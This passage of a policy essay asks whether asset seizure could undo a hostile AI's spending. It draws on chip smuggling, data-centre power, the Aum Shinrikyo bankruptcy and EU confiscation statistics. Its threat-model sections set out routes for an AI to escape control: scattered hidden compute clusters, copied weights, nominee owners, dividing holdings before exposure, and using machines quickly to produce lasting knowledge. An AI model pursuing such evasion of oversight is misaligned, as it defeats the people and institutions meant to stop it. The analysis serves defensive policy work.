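By November the Senate had put the measure into its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). It was still not law on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted one campaigner's estimate of up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass. The Senate has passed a separate bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their reports. The MineOne case began with a tip, so rewarding tips may well prove as useful as the more technical measure.

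Nvidia has moved a little faster. On 30 November it said that some overseas companies that rent out AI computing would have to run Fleet Intelligence, a program that verifies which chips they have and where the chips are. The program covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. That coverage is modest, given that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers alone, though none had shipped.

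The program does not send data directly to Nvidia and cannot by itself identify smuggled stock (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, citing TechCrunch). It seems designed for customers who agree to an audit. In-person checks can also fail. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site, but prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China (EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026)).

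Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that smugglers had got Nvidia hardware into China, and blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow. He attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). Nvidia has an interest in this explanation, but it matches prosecutors' accounts, in which the chips usually passed through several owners before they crossed a border.

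Location checks would probably work best on a holder that wants to keep buying chips, because it has something to lose by failing one. A hostile AI that already had all the chips it needed would lack that incentive. A chip that stopped responding would still be a warning, and a warning in the first week is far more useful than an indictment two years later. No current measure would let a manufacturer switch off a chip in hostile hands.

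### A few racks and a gigawatt

A server with eight AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as four electric ovens. The 400 older chips in the Tampa case would fill about 50 such servers and need perhaps a third of a megawatt. An ordinary commercial building could house them.

The Super Micro shipments were much larger. If the diverted servers cost between $300,000 and $500,000 each, $510 million would have bought between 1,000 and 1,700 of them. Together they would need roughly 15 megawatts before cooling. This is only a rough inference from typical prices, but any power company would notice an industrial customer using that much electricity.

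Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, ranked Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. It draws as much power as nearly 800,000 average American homes, or about 60 times the estimate for all the servers in the Super Micro case. Nobody could run a data centre that size secretly in a country with a functioning government, because it needs substations, high-voltage lines, cooling plant and planning permission, and outsiders can estimate its capacity from satellite photographs.

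But many small sites can together use as much electricity as a large one. The most efficient mining machines on sale in 2021 used about 30 joules per trillion guesses. At that rate, the 30 exahashes per second that Cambridge attributed to China in September 2021 would have needed about 900 megawatts. The real figure was probably higher because many machines were older. If the Cambridge data are roughly right, Chinese miners were secretly using about as much electricity as Colossus 2 does now.

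Mining is easier to spread across many sites than most computing, because each machine guesses alone and hardly needs to communicate. Running a trained AI model takes one server or a few, with fast links between their chips, so a thousand copies can run in a thousand places. Training a new leading model normally takes tens of thousands of chips that exchange results continually, so developers put them in one place. Scattered hidden hardware would therefore suit an AI trying to keep many copies of itself running much better than one trying to build a stronger successor. This inference rests on how the work is organised today, and better methods of training across distant sites would weaken it.

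In 2024 METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, judged that the authorities would find it hard to shut down AI agents spread over many small hidden clusters. Its staff disagreed about whether such agents could ever operate at a large scale.

The Chinese mining figures support METR's judgement about small clusters, since some hidden miners have apparently operated for years despite the country's ban. But those human miners had relatives, neighbours and local businesses with reasons to keep quiet. An AI would have to pay people to keep quiet, and they might stop once the police told them their customer was an AI.

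In November 2025 Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo argued that large secret operations are impractical, because data centres are too big and complicated for anyone to build easily from smuggled parts and Nvidia does not repair restricted products. He was defending his employer's record, and the Super Micro indictment four months later described a diversion of servers worth half a billion dollars. The buyers were in China, though, where they could presumably use ordinary buildings and power contracts. The smuggling cases are therefore good evidence that hardware can reach a country that will shelter it, but much weaker evidence that anyone could hide the same quantity in a country that was looking for it.

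### What a seized data centre is worth

A state that takes over a data centre gets land, a building, a grid connection and the machines inside. The grid connection may be the most durable part, and it may be why buyers competed for MineOne's land even though its machines had to be removed.

The chips lose value much faster. Nvidia brings out a new generation every year or two, and customers who can buy the new chips will pay little for the old ones. The servers in the Super Micro case went to China in 2024 and 2025, and the defendant who denies the charges is due in court in May 2027. If agents had seized the servers at the border and held them as evidence until then, the government would be selling outdated equipment. Storing chips costs far less than keeping a yacht, but selling them early would probably still bring in much more than selling them late.

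A data centre is useful to its owner only while other people provide constant electricity and a network link and replace whatever breaks. Losing some of these services would affect it much sooner than losing others.

A power company can cut off a building in minutes, and a grid operator can do it without a court deciding who owns the machines. Kazakhstan's miners lost their income this way but kept their hardware. A site with its own generators can run until its fuel runs out, and fuel deliveries are easy to stop at the gate. Without a network link, the machines could still run but could not earn money or act on anything outside.

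Withholding parts and repairs is much slower, as it was with the airliners in Russia. A server has fewer moving parts than an airliner and puts nobody's life at risk when it fails, so a small cluster could probably run for years while its owner used parts from broken machines to repair the others. A large site would have failures every day and need technicians in the building, who can stop coming to work.

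Suppose a hostile AI's company spent $400 million on 1,000 servers, and the police raided the site a year later. If the servers then sold for $160 million, creditors would recover 40% of the purchase price. The AI would lose the use of the servers as soon as the police cut the power, but the raid could not undo the year of computing already done.

### Rented computing

Anyone who needs computing can also rent it from a company that owns the machines. A tenant who pays by the hour owns no machines for the state to seize. A trustee is also unlikely to recover the rent, because an honest provider gave fair value for it, as Golf Channel did. At most, the tenant's estate could claim back rent paid in advance for time not yet used.

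Once someone has identified the tenant, cutting off rented computing is easier than seizing machines. The provider can close the account in minutes without getting a warrant, moving equipment or finding a buyer, and has no maintenance to pay for afterwards. Rented computing is therefore a poor way to store wealth, because the tenant buys it in small amounts and the provider can refuse the next purchase.

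Until recently, Chinese AI developers could get round the export ban by renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close this gap, and a revised bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would permanently ban such remote access to the most advanced chips. Nvidia says it is applying the rule and supports legislation to give the rule an explicit basis in federal law, which suggests that the department's present authority is open to challenge.

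The developers rented from companies that knew, or could have found out, who their customers were, and the gap lasted because renting to them was not clearly forbidden. If a hostile AI rented through a respectable company, the provider would be willing to refuse it but would see no reason to. Broughel discusses a proposal to address this by making firms liable for serving unregistered agents. Many providers would need to apply such a check at once, or the AI could open an account with another one.

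### Products that anyone can copy

Computers also produce things that outlast them. The most important example is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Whoever has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Even a large model's weights may take up less than a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback.

A House of Representatives committee concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model, but no court has tested that finding. DeepSeek has published the model's weights for anyone to download. If the committee is right, American agents could seize all of those chips and the model would still be on computers around the world, because the chips, like Stanford's commercials, had already served their purpose.

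Forfeiture was designed for things that exist in one place, but courts have some power over copied files. A judge can order a company to delete them, or a government can take over the copyright. These measures work only on people who can be found and who obey, and nobody can prove that the last copy is gone.

Weights are a limited form of stored power. They do nothing without hardware, so an AI that kept copies of itself but lost its computers would survive but be unable to act. It would have to buy or rent more machines while people were looking for it. Weights also go out of date as competitors release better models.

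Research results last longer than servers and take less to use. A device design or a list of flaws in widely used software may fill only a few pages, and using it may not require a special computer. Research results are the hardest product of computing power to recover, so they fit the claim that early spending is safe better than servers do. An AI that expected to lose its machines would do best to use them quickly to produce knowledge. But much of that knowledge would be worth less if the AI had no more money, since using a factory design, for example, requires building the factory.

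### Who would own an AI's servers

Since an AI cannot hold property, every server it bought would belong on paper to a person or a company. No reported case has tested whether the straw-owner rule from the Amadea case would defeat that owner's claim, so what follows is inference.

The easiest case is a person the AI pays to put his name on the papers. He spent none of his own money, does not use the machines and does as he is told. The forfeiture statute's exclusion of nominees would seem to cover him, and it does not depend on whether the party behind him could legally own anything. His lawyers would argue that if the law recognises nobody behind him, he must be the owner. That argument has some logic, but the Second Circuit asked what Khudainatov would lose when the state took the yacht, and this holder would lose only his fee.

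Servers that a company bought with its own earnings are harder to seize. LoPucki argued that a program could control such a company from inside. The company would have paid for the machines, be using them, and bear the loss if the government took them, so a court would probably let it contest the case. The government would then have to prove that the servers were connected with an offence. That should be manageable if the chips were smuggled or the money came from fraud. If the company had earned its money honestly, there might be no offence to rely on until the AI did something harmful, and the government would need a preventive power like the one Biden used against MineOne.

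An investor who had paid for half the servers, believing he was backing an ordinary data centre, could raise the innocent-owner defence and might keep his share. This would complicate the division of the proceeds, but it would not stop the police from turning the machines off while the court decided.

The AI's main difficulty with human holders may be their loyalty. Willy Sun, the Taiwanese broker who pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case on 12 November, must give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask for it. He is under home detention in New York, and two of his bank accounts are frozen. A person who held servers for an AI could make the same deal on the day of his arrest and tell prosecutors where the servers were.

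## Aum Shinrikyo's spending before its exposure

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo held part of its property in the names of leading followers, which made that property much harder for victims to find. Believers may be more loyal as straw owners than people hired for a fee. The sect also spent money on weapons, which it used to kill people in two cities before the police raided it.

### How the sect grew rich

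Shoko Asahara founded Aum in the 1980s. In August 1989 the Tokyo Metropolitan Government registered it as a religious corporation, which gave it large tax breaks. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) explains that the law barred officials from investigating a registered group's "religious activities or doctrine". In practice this protection covered almost everything a registered group did, including running businesses for profit.

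Japanese police valued Aum at about ¥430 million in 1989 and ¥100 billion by 1995, or roughly $4.3 million and $1 billion at the time. According to the Cult Education Institute's *25 years after Tokyo subway attack*, the sect asked new members to donate everything they owned. It also sold yoga lessons and books, ran computer service centres, and charged for initiation rites.

The ¥100 billion figure is probably much too high. Crime Library's *False Prophet*, a popular account, cites an estimate of more than $150 million, plus yearly income of $23 million from the computer business and $10 million from donations. Six years of that income would total about $200 million. *False Prophet* also reports that the sect's finance officials boasted of a billion dollars. World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that in February 1995 members abducted an estate agent,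 Kiyoshi Kariya, to extract money for the sect, which would be surprising if it had a billion dollars.

### What the money bought

Aum bought land, houses and industrial sites in the early 1990s, while Japanese property prices were falling. It spent $120,000 on one recruiting campaign. In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament, and all of them lost badly.

The sect's New York office, which opened in 1987, looked for high-tech equipment and software, and Senate investigators told a hearing that the sect had sought weapons in Russia and uranium ore in Australia (Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told*). From about November 1993 to late December 1994, the sect worked on a plant for making sarin, a nerve gas, at its compound in the village of Kamikuishiki near Mount Fuji. Japan's Ministry of Justice describes the plant as nearly completed.

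Much of the labour came from followers who lived together at the compound. They had given Aum all their possessions and presumably did not ask for market wages, so Aum avoided the difficulty of buying talent. This also left a trustee very few salary payments to examine.

Some American companies grew suspicious about why Aum and its front companies wanted their products, and some sales fell through. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that other companies asked the wrong questions or did not care. A suspicious supplier could therefore only delay a purchase, unless every other supplier was suspicious too.

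### Five years of warnings

In November 1989, three months after registration, Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented opponents of the sect, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. The police did not connect Aum to the killings. Senate staff heard that the sect had felt safe from the government when it decided to silence Sakamoto, and that the lack of a response encouraged it to go further.

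In May 1994 Aum followers tried to kill another lawyer with sarin. On 27 June they released the gas in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people and injuring more than 500. Over the following months newspapers reported traces of sarin near the compound and linked Aum to the Matsumoto attack. The sect denied the link, and the police still did not raid it.

On 20 March 1995 Aum members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 12 people and injuring about 5,500. The police raided the group's compound two days later. On 16 May they found Asahara in a hidden compartment and arrested him. By the end of October they had arrested about 400 members.

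The raid came nearly nine months after the Matsumoto attack and more than five years after the Sakamoto murders. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* quotes Yuji Nakamura, a lawyer for the victims, as saying that the police could have prevented the subway attack. He is not neutral, but the dates support him. If the police had solved the Sakamoto case quickly, they would have faced a group worth a few million dollars, with no chemical plant.

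The objection that spent money is safe assumes that institutions act only once they recognise an actor as hostile. Aum hid its crimes, but it openly picketed government offices, stood for election and published its prophecies of war. The police had grounds for suspicion well before they acted, and much of the delay was due to the law on religion and officials' reluctance to test it.

When the police did prepare to act, the sect seems to have expected it. Japanese courts later found that Asahara had ordered the subway attack to disrupt raids he thought were imminent. An owner who expects to have a weapon seized has a reason to use it first, a danger that did not arise with yachts or shares.

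### Nine months without a trustee

The authorities applied in mid-1995 to dissolve Aum as a religious corporation. The Tokyo District Court granted the request on 30 October, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in January 1996. Aum lost its legal status and tax privileges, though its followers could keep meeting and working together.

Nakamura told the Public Security Intelligence Agency, which monitors the successor groups, that Aum had begun hiding assets by about June 1995. His team wanted a court to declare the sect bankrupt and appoint a trustee, which required showing that Aum owed more than it owned. They did not know what it owned, so they collected property records from registries around the country, including those for buildings in followers' names, asked each local authority for its tax valuation, and traced bank deposits as best they could. They filed the bankruptcy petition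 in December.

A Japanese court normally rules on a bankruptcy petition within a month. The ruling on Aum's took until March 1996 because the proposed trustee, Saburo Abe, could not find an office to rent, as landlords feared a gas attack. The victims' families had contributed ¥4 million towards the costs and the government added about ¥100 million, without which, Nakamura thinks, the case would have struggled.

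A trustee can undo gifts to followers only if he knows about them, and he cannot start looking for them until a court appoints him. Aum had about nine months before that happened. Japan did better with the Unification Church, whose account transactions stopped as soon as its liquidation began on 4 March 2026. The liquidator had secured at least ¥40 billion by late April (Jiji Press' *40 B. Yen Secured in Liquidation of Unification Church in Japan*). The two cases are only loosely comparable, since the Unification Church had no nerve gas and was probably far richer than Aum.

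By October 1998 Abe had sold almost everything he could find and had ¥960 million to distribute, less than 1% of the police estimate of Aum's wealth. Victims of the two gas attacks received about 23% of their claims and neighbours of the sect's buildings about 18%, according to The Japan Times' *Last payments set for victims of Aum* (1998). Families of people who died on the subway got about ¥28.5 million of the ¥126 million they had sought. The court had dismissed many claims by former followers who wanted their donations back.

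Victims would have received even less if the national and local governments and the subway operator had not given up their own claims. The Japan Times' *Senior Aum member fined 100 million yen* (1997) reported that courts had ordered eight individual members to pay the plaintiffs ¥100 million in total, but none had paid.

### The debt that the successors took on

While Abe, the trustee, was selling Aum's old property, its followers were earning new money. By the group's own account, it took in about ¥2.6 billion from 1997 to 1999, including ¥1.6 billion from computer shops where about 200 followers worked. It spent most of this on new facilities and on supporting members (Cult Education Institute's *Aum announces 1997-99 sales revenue of 2.6 billion yen*). The revenue was more than two and a half times what the trustee paid out in 1998.

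In December 1999 Aum admitted its part in the crimes, apologized, and paid its first compensation, ¥4.97 million from selling a property to a town. Parliament had passed a special act that year on recovering property that belonged in the estates of certain bankrupt organizations, and the prospect of losing more may have encouraged the apology.

The main successor group, now called Aleph, was a separate legal body and did not automatically owe Aum's debts. It became liable by signing an agreement with Abe in July 2000 to take on whatever the estate still owed the victims, and to pay ¥960 million of it by June 2005. By that deadline it had paid ¥568 million, partly in property held in followers' names, and it negotiated three more years for the rest.

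The bankruptcy effectively ended in 2008. That year, parliament passed a relief law under which the state paid victims up to ¥30 million each, depending on their injuries, and took over the corresponding claims against the group. A Tokyo District Court judgment published by Courts of Japan (2019) gives the status, as of 2018, of 1,203 victims' claims totalling ¥3.82 billion.

| Who paid | Amount | Share of claims |
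|---|---|---|
| Aum's bankruptcy estate, including what Aleph paid the trustee | ¥1,551 million | 41% |
| The Japanese state, under the relief law | ¥826 million | 22% |
| Aleph, from November 2008 | ¥357 million | 9% |
| Hikari no Wa, a group that split from Aleph | ¥33 million | 1% |
| Individual members, and money left with the trustee | ¥26 million | 1% |
| Nobody yet | ¥1,030 million | 27% |

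Aum, its members and its successors had therefore covered about half of the claims in 23 years. That share overstates the compensation for victims as a whole, because only about 1,200 of more than 6,000 victims filed claims in the bankruptcy. Nakamura believes the others were afraid to file.

Aleph disputed the last ¥1.03 billion. After 41 mediation sessions failed, an organisation of victims' lawyers, to which Abe had transferred the claims, sued in 2018. Aleph argued that its promise came from a religious wish to help and that no court could enforce it. The judges disagreed, noting signs that Aleph had held more than ¥1 billion in October 2017, enough to pay roughly the whole sum.

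The Supreme Court settled the matter in 2020, after Aleph had begun moving its money. Aleph's reported assets fell from about ¥1.3 billion in 2019 to about ¥40 million, according to Cult Education Institute's *Aum successor accused of hiding assets to avoid paying redress*. Officials found about ¥700 million in unreported Aleph assets under the names of affiliated businesses. Aleph had lent affiliates about ¥220 million, transferred its right to repayment to other affiliates, and paid high fees to use buildings, according to Yomiuri Shimbun's *Aleph, Aum Supreme Truth Cult’s Successor, Fails to Report ¥700 Million*.

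The victims' lawyers can seize only what belongs to Aleph. By November 2025 they had collected about ¥50 million, roughly one year's interest at the rate in the 2019 judgment. Aleph had been paying Asahara's wife ¥400,000 a month since about 2002, officially for the use of her paintings. If the payments never stopped, she had received about ¥110 million by then, more than twice what the lawyers had collected.

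In September 2025 a government commission extended restrictions on Aleph, including a ban on receiving donations. It found that Asahara's second son had told senior members he intended to stop the compensation payments (Cult Education Institute's *Japan to keep restricting Aum Shinrikyo successor group's activities*). The son denies ever belonging to Aleph and is suing the government over an attempted inspection of his home (Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader’s 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt*, 2026).

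### What the raids could undo

The objection's third premise, that purchases stay useful after exposure, was false for Aum's buildings and equipment. The police took control of the compound within two days of the subway attack, the sect never finished its plant, and the trustee sold the property he could find. If Aum had planned to keep its purchases for a later war, the plan failed in March 1995.

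Recovering Aum Shinrikyo's assets could not undo what the sect had already done with them. Recovery takes an asset from its owner and gives someone else its price. That can come close to undoing financial harm, as when a Madoff customer gets his savings back, but it could do almost nothing to undo the gas attacks. The sect's crimes caused 27 deaths. Even if Abe, the bankruptcy trustee, had found the whole ¥100 billion and paid every claim in full, he could not have reversed any of them.

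Aum's organisation also partly survived the raids. Its spending on recruitment had brought in followers who worked in its shops, and they remained after the money was gone, as did the candidates whom FTX's donations helped elect. A court could dissolve the corporation that employed the followers, but this would not change their beliefs.

The most serious objection to using Aum as a warning is that it wasted most of what it spent, and the evidence for this is good. Asahara got about 1,700 of some 500,000 votes cast in his election. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls the biological programme the most extensive found outside a government, but the sect's attempts failed repeatedly. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drew on the accounts of key insiders and described difficulties in the chemical work as well. A group with that much money and several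 years of near-freedom might have been expected to do far more damage.

But Aum's wasteful spending did not make it harmless. Bleek also concludes that repeated failure did not discourage the sect, and its money allowed it to keep trying. The election campaign may have done harm beyond the money spent on it, since many observers in Japan regard the defeat as the point at which Aum gave up on ordinary politics and turned towards violence.

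Aum's failures suggest that it lacked skill more than money. If so, confiscating half its fortune in 1993 might have changed little, while arresting a few of its specialists could have changed a great deal. This is somewhat reassuring about rich but incompetent groups, but much less so about an AI, whose technical skill would be the main reason to worry about it.

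## How much criminal wealth is ever recovered

The usual recovery is closer to the Aum case, in which the trustee found less than 1% of the group's supposed fortune, than to the Madoff and FTX cases. Those two are famous partly because so much money came back.

The two frauds also had advantages that most cases lack. Both collapsed in public when customers asked for their money, so investigators didn't have to uncover them. Much of the money had gone to rich recipients or into saleable shares within reach of American courts, and the sums were large enough to justify years of legal fees. In drug cases, buyers don't file claims for the money they spent, and no trustee tries to recover it.

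The percentages also have different denominators. The Madoff recovery rate, about 76%, is a share of customers' allowed claims, while estimates for crime in general are shares of everything criminals took in, including money they immediately paid to suppliers and helpers. This difference exaggerates the gap between the famous cases and the rest, but probably does not explain most of it.

### Two per cent frozen, one per cent confiscated

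According to the most widely quoted estimate, from *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) by the EU's police agency, Europol, member states froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated (the European term for forfeited) about 1.1%.

Europol asked the national offices that trace criminal assets how much their countries had frozen and confiscated. Twenty-one offices gave figures for freezing and fifteen for confiscation. Europol averaged the figures, leaving out the highest and lowest, and calculated the average as a share of national income. Applying that share to the whole EU gave about €2.4 billion frozen and €1.2 billion confiscated a year. Europol then divided these sums by €110 billion, the Italian research centre Transcrime's estimate of yearly revenue from illegal markets, which gives about 2.2% frozen and 1.1% confiscated.

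In every year of the survey, the highest confiscation figure from a single office was between about €1.5 billion and €4 billion, more than Europol's estimate for the entire EU. Adding back the highest figures, which were excluded as extremes, would raise the confiscated share to roughly 3% and the frozen share to roughly 8%. These shares could be too high, because some offices reported everything they were holding rather than what they had taken that year.

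The €110 billion is even less certain. It was about 0.9% of the EU's income in 2010. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, drawing on earlier studies, estimated in 2011 that criminal proceeds came to 3.6% of world income, or $2.1 trillion in 2009. If the EU matched the world figure, its criminals would have taken in some €440 billion a year, and the confiscated share would fall to about 0.3%. Europol itself cites a warning that many such totals are "mythical numbers" built on unclear data.

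The UN office's estimate is lower still. It estimated that authorities seized or froze about 0.2% of the $1.6 trillion criminals laundered worldwide, or about $3 billion. Yet one office in Europol's survey reported more than €9 billion frozen in 2010 alone. Either the two figures cover different things or one of them is badly wrong.

National figures have the same weakness:

- In Britain, the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, estimated that the state confiscated about 26 pence of every £100 of criminal proceeds in 2012–13. It had collected £133 million, so the estimate implies proceeds of about £51 billion.
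- In the United States, the Treasury estimated in 2015 that crime other than tax evasion generated about $300 billion a year. Federal forfeitures at the time brought in a few billion dollars a year, or perhaps 1% to 2%. A single case can distort that share, since JPMorgan's $1.7 billion forfeiture over Madoff was more than half of 1% by itself.
- In Germany, criminals launder about €100 billion a year by the estimate in Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Bundestag beschließt neue Befugnisse für den Zoll*. The government expects new customs powers to bring in €308 million a year from 2028, about 0.3% of that sum, on top of what it already collects.

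The German total is almost as large as Transcrime's total for the whole EU. Some of the money laundered in Germany presumably comes from crimes committed elsewhere, but the definitions must differ as well.

Later official statements include little new data. *Commission Assesses EU's Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime* (Wahl, 2020) reported that the European Commission was still using Europol's 2% and 1%. In 2026 a paper by Cyprus, which then chaired meetings of EU ministers, put the confiscation rate below 2% and criminal income at €139 billion or more, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers make better recovery of criminal assets a priority*. The true share could be a fraction of 1% or several per cent, but no plausible correction would bring it near Madoff's 76%.

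### Where the money drops out

The share finally recovered can be low even when the police are competent. Suppose criminals take in 100, and the authorities have a fair chance of success at each step towards recovering it. The percentages below are illustrative assumptions.

| Step | Assumed share that gets through | Left of the original 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Police discover the crime and look into the money | 40% | 40 |
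| They trace it to property that still exists | 50% | 20 |
| They freeze the property before anyone moves it | 50% | 10 |
| Foreign authorities cooperate where necessary | 70% | 7 |
| A court accepts the link with crime | 70% | 4.9 |
| The state sells the property for part of its value | 60% | 2.9 |

The first three steps remove 90 of the 100. Most crime never leads to a financial investigation, and criminals spend part of their income on things no court can collect. Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* describes Europol's finding that more than 60% of criminal networks in the EU use corruption, and that the bribes are tiny compared with their profits. Tracing depends on access to records, and Europol found that many national offices could not properly search company registers, bank account databases or court decisions.

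The fall from 10 to 4.9 roughly matches Europol's finding that about half of frozen property ends in confiscation. Failures of proof explain only part of the gap. Courts sometimes return property to victims before the final judgment, and the confiscation figures leave this out. Europol says that three to six years typically pass between freezing and confiscation, during which the property can lose value. Property confiscated in one year was therefore usually frozen several years earlier, so the 50% figure is not based on the same assets at both stages.

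Cooperation between countries is also slow. Eurojust, the EU agency that links national prosecutors, calls speeding it up one of the key challenges in international financial crime. Assets such as the yachts lose value on resale, but cash loses nothing when the state takes it.

Perfecting any single step does not help much. If police discovered every crime, the final sum would rise from 2.9 to only 7.4. Raising all six probabilities by ten percentage points would bring it to about 8.1. A government that wants to recover more has to improve the whole process, which is roughly what the EU has tried to do.

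### The EU's new rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/1260* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) sets minimum rules on freezing and confiscating criminal proceeds that member states must write into their own law. Parliament adopted it by 598 votes to 19 (European Parliament, *Revision of the directive on the freezing and confiscation of proceeds*). The rules apply mainly to organised and serious crime, including cyberattacks, terrorism and breaches of EU sanctions.

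Some of the rules are meant to speed up tracing and freezing. National tracing offices get direct access to land, company, vehicle and bank account registers, and must answer each other's urgent requests within eight hours if the information is in those registers. If an office finds property for another country and sees that it is about to disappear, it can hold the property for up to seven working days while a court considers a freezing order.

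Other rules widen what courts can take:

- A court can confiscate property that a suspect passed to someone else if the recipient knew, or ought to have known, that the purpose was to avoid confiscation. A gift or an absurdly low price counts as evidence, and so does a transfer to a relative or associate that leaves the suspect in control.
- It can confiscate without a conviction if a prosecution has begun but cannot continue because the suspect is ill, has fled or has died, or because a time limit shorter than 15 years has run out. The evidence must have been good enough for a conviction to be possible.
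- It can confiscate unexplained wealth that turns up in a criminal investigation, without proof of a particular offence, if it is satisfied that the wealth came from serious, profitable crime within a criminal organisation. It may consider whether the owner's lawful income could have paid for the property.
- The authorities can sell frozen property before the final judgment if it is losing value quickly, costs too much to keep for what it is worth, or needs expertise they lack. They must hold the proceeds until the court decides.

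The rule on recipients is weaker than an American clawback in one respect, because it lets an innocent recipient keep a gift unless she should have realised what it was for. The provision on fugitives would suit a case like Jho Low's, and the provision on early sale would suit AI chips.

The 25 EU member states bound by the confiscation directive, all except Denmark and Ireland, had to comply by 23 November 2026. Italy met the deadline with a decree that took effect on 31 October, according to NT+ Diritto's *Confisca, recepita la direttiva Ue* (2026). Germany's bill passed through committee on 23 September, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur grenzüberschreitenden Vermögensabschöpfung* (2026), but ntv's *Entziehung von ergaunertem Vermögen soll leichter werden* (2026) reported that on 25 September it still needed another body's consent. In Cyprus, a parliamentary committee was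 still discussing the bill on 7 October, according to Cyprus Mail's *MPs discuss EU directive on confiscating ill-gotten gains* (2026).

There seems to be no official count yet of the countries that met the deadline, and the European Commission has until November 2028 to report on how they have applied the directive. Some were probably late, since the Commission was still pressing Belgium, Bulgaria and Slovenia over a related directive on sanctions offences months after its May 2025 deadline.

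The directive also requires countries to send the Commission yearly figures for the value of what they freeze and confiscate. These should eventually give a better measure of how much is recovered than Europol's survey, but they will not help estimate how much criminals earn.

### The objection from property rights

Wide confiscation powers worry people with no links to organised crime. When a court can take property without proof of a particular offence, the owner is under pressure to show where the money came from, even if the burden of proof formally stays with the state. This may be hard for someone who has saved cash for decades or whose family business kept poor accounts. The directive also lets courts consider whether an owner is connected to people linked to a criminal organisation, which could count against a relative who did nothing wrong.

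Freezing property harms its owner before any court has reached a conclusion. If about half of frozen property is never confiscated, some owners must have lost the use of lawful property for years. Europol's figures do not show how many, because that half also includes money that went to victims and property that lost value.

The directive requires authorities to give reasons for an order and tell the owner about it, though they may delay notice of a freeze to protect an investigation. Owners can challenge freezing, confiscation and early sale in court, and have a right of access to a lawyer. Recipients who acted in good faith keep their rights. Countries may also let courts decline to order or carry out a confiscation that would cause undue hardship.

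Some of these protections look weaker on a close reading. The directive leaves each country's rules on free legal aid unchanged, so an owner whose accounts are frozen may have a right to a lawyer but no money to pay for one. The phrase "a national court is satisfied" does not specify how strong the evidence must be, so much depends on national judges.

Italy has added its own limits. Italpress' *Il Cdm approva il recupero e la confisca dei beni* reports that the draft decree required a link in time between the purchase of the property and the crimes, so a court could not take a house that someone bought long before the crimes began. Diritto.it's *Confisca dei beni* explains that the name on the title would not be enough to confiscate property passed to others, and the court would have to establish that the recipient knew of the plan to avoid confiscation. That appears to protect recipients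 more than the directive's "ought to have known" standard.

A separate German law goes further than the directive. It will let the customs service investigate and secure valuable assets of doubtful origin without suspecting anyone of a crime. The law is generally meant for assets above €100,000, or €50,000 for registered goods such as houses and cars, and a panel of finance judges makes the final decision. The thresholds protect people with modest savings, though the €50,000 threshold would exclude few houses.

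The property objection is strong for small owners, because a mistaken freeze can ruin them and the public gains little. It is weaker for an owner with billions in servers whom the authorities have good reason to think dangerous. But a law written for that owner also applies to everyone else, so the extreme case does not remove the objection.

### One very large owner

Even if criminals as a group keep 97% or more of what they take in, it is doubtful that a hostile AI could expect to do the same. The average covers huge numbers of dealers, smugglers and fraudsters, most of whom hold too little to justify a long search. If several governments regarded an AI as a threat, many agencies would work on its case at once. Large purchases also leave entries in land, company and electricity records.

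Suppose the authorities in the earlier illustration already know about the owner. They trace 90% of the owner's property and freeze 80% of that in time, and foreign authorities and courts each approve 90% of what reaches them. About 58 of the original 100 then remains before any sale, compared with 4.9 in the earlier illustration. The discount on resale would hardly matter to a government that only wanted to stop the owner from using the property.

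However, these better odds apply only after exposure. Before then, a careful owner could divide its holdings among many small companies, so that nobody noticed one large owner, and move what mattered most to a country that would refuse to help recover it. If the odds of foreign cooperation are zero, nothing is recovered, however good the other odds are, as lessors with aircraft in Russia discovered. A capable AI would probably also plan for this better than the average criminal does.

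European law might also work badly against an AI owner, partly because the AI's companies might have earned their money honestly. Servers used in a cyberattack would count as instruments of the offence, but confiscating them normally requires a conviction, or a prosecution stopped by illness, flight, death or a time limit, and the defendant would have to be a human helper. The power to confiscate unexplained wealth applies only where a criminal organisation is involved. EU law defines that as more than two people acting together, so an AI with a single hired nominee might fall outside it.

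Size therefore seems to help the authorities a great deal once they are looking, but much less before then. Europol's 1% figure does not separate money that nobody ever found from money that the authorities found and failed to keep, except for the half that is lost after freezing. If most of the loss happens earlier, as in the illustration, the low rate mainly shows how well criminals hide. That would support the objection's first premise, that institutions act late, more than the claim that purchases stay useful after exposure.
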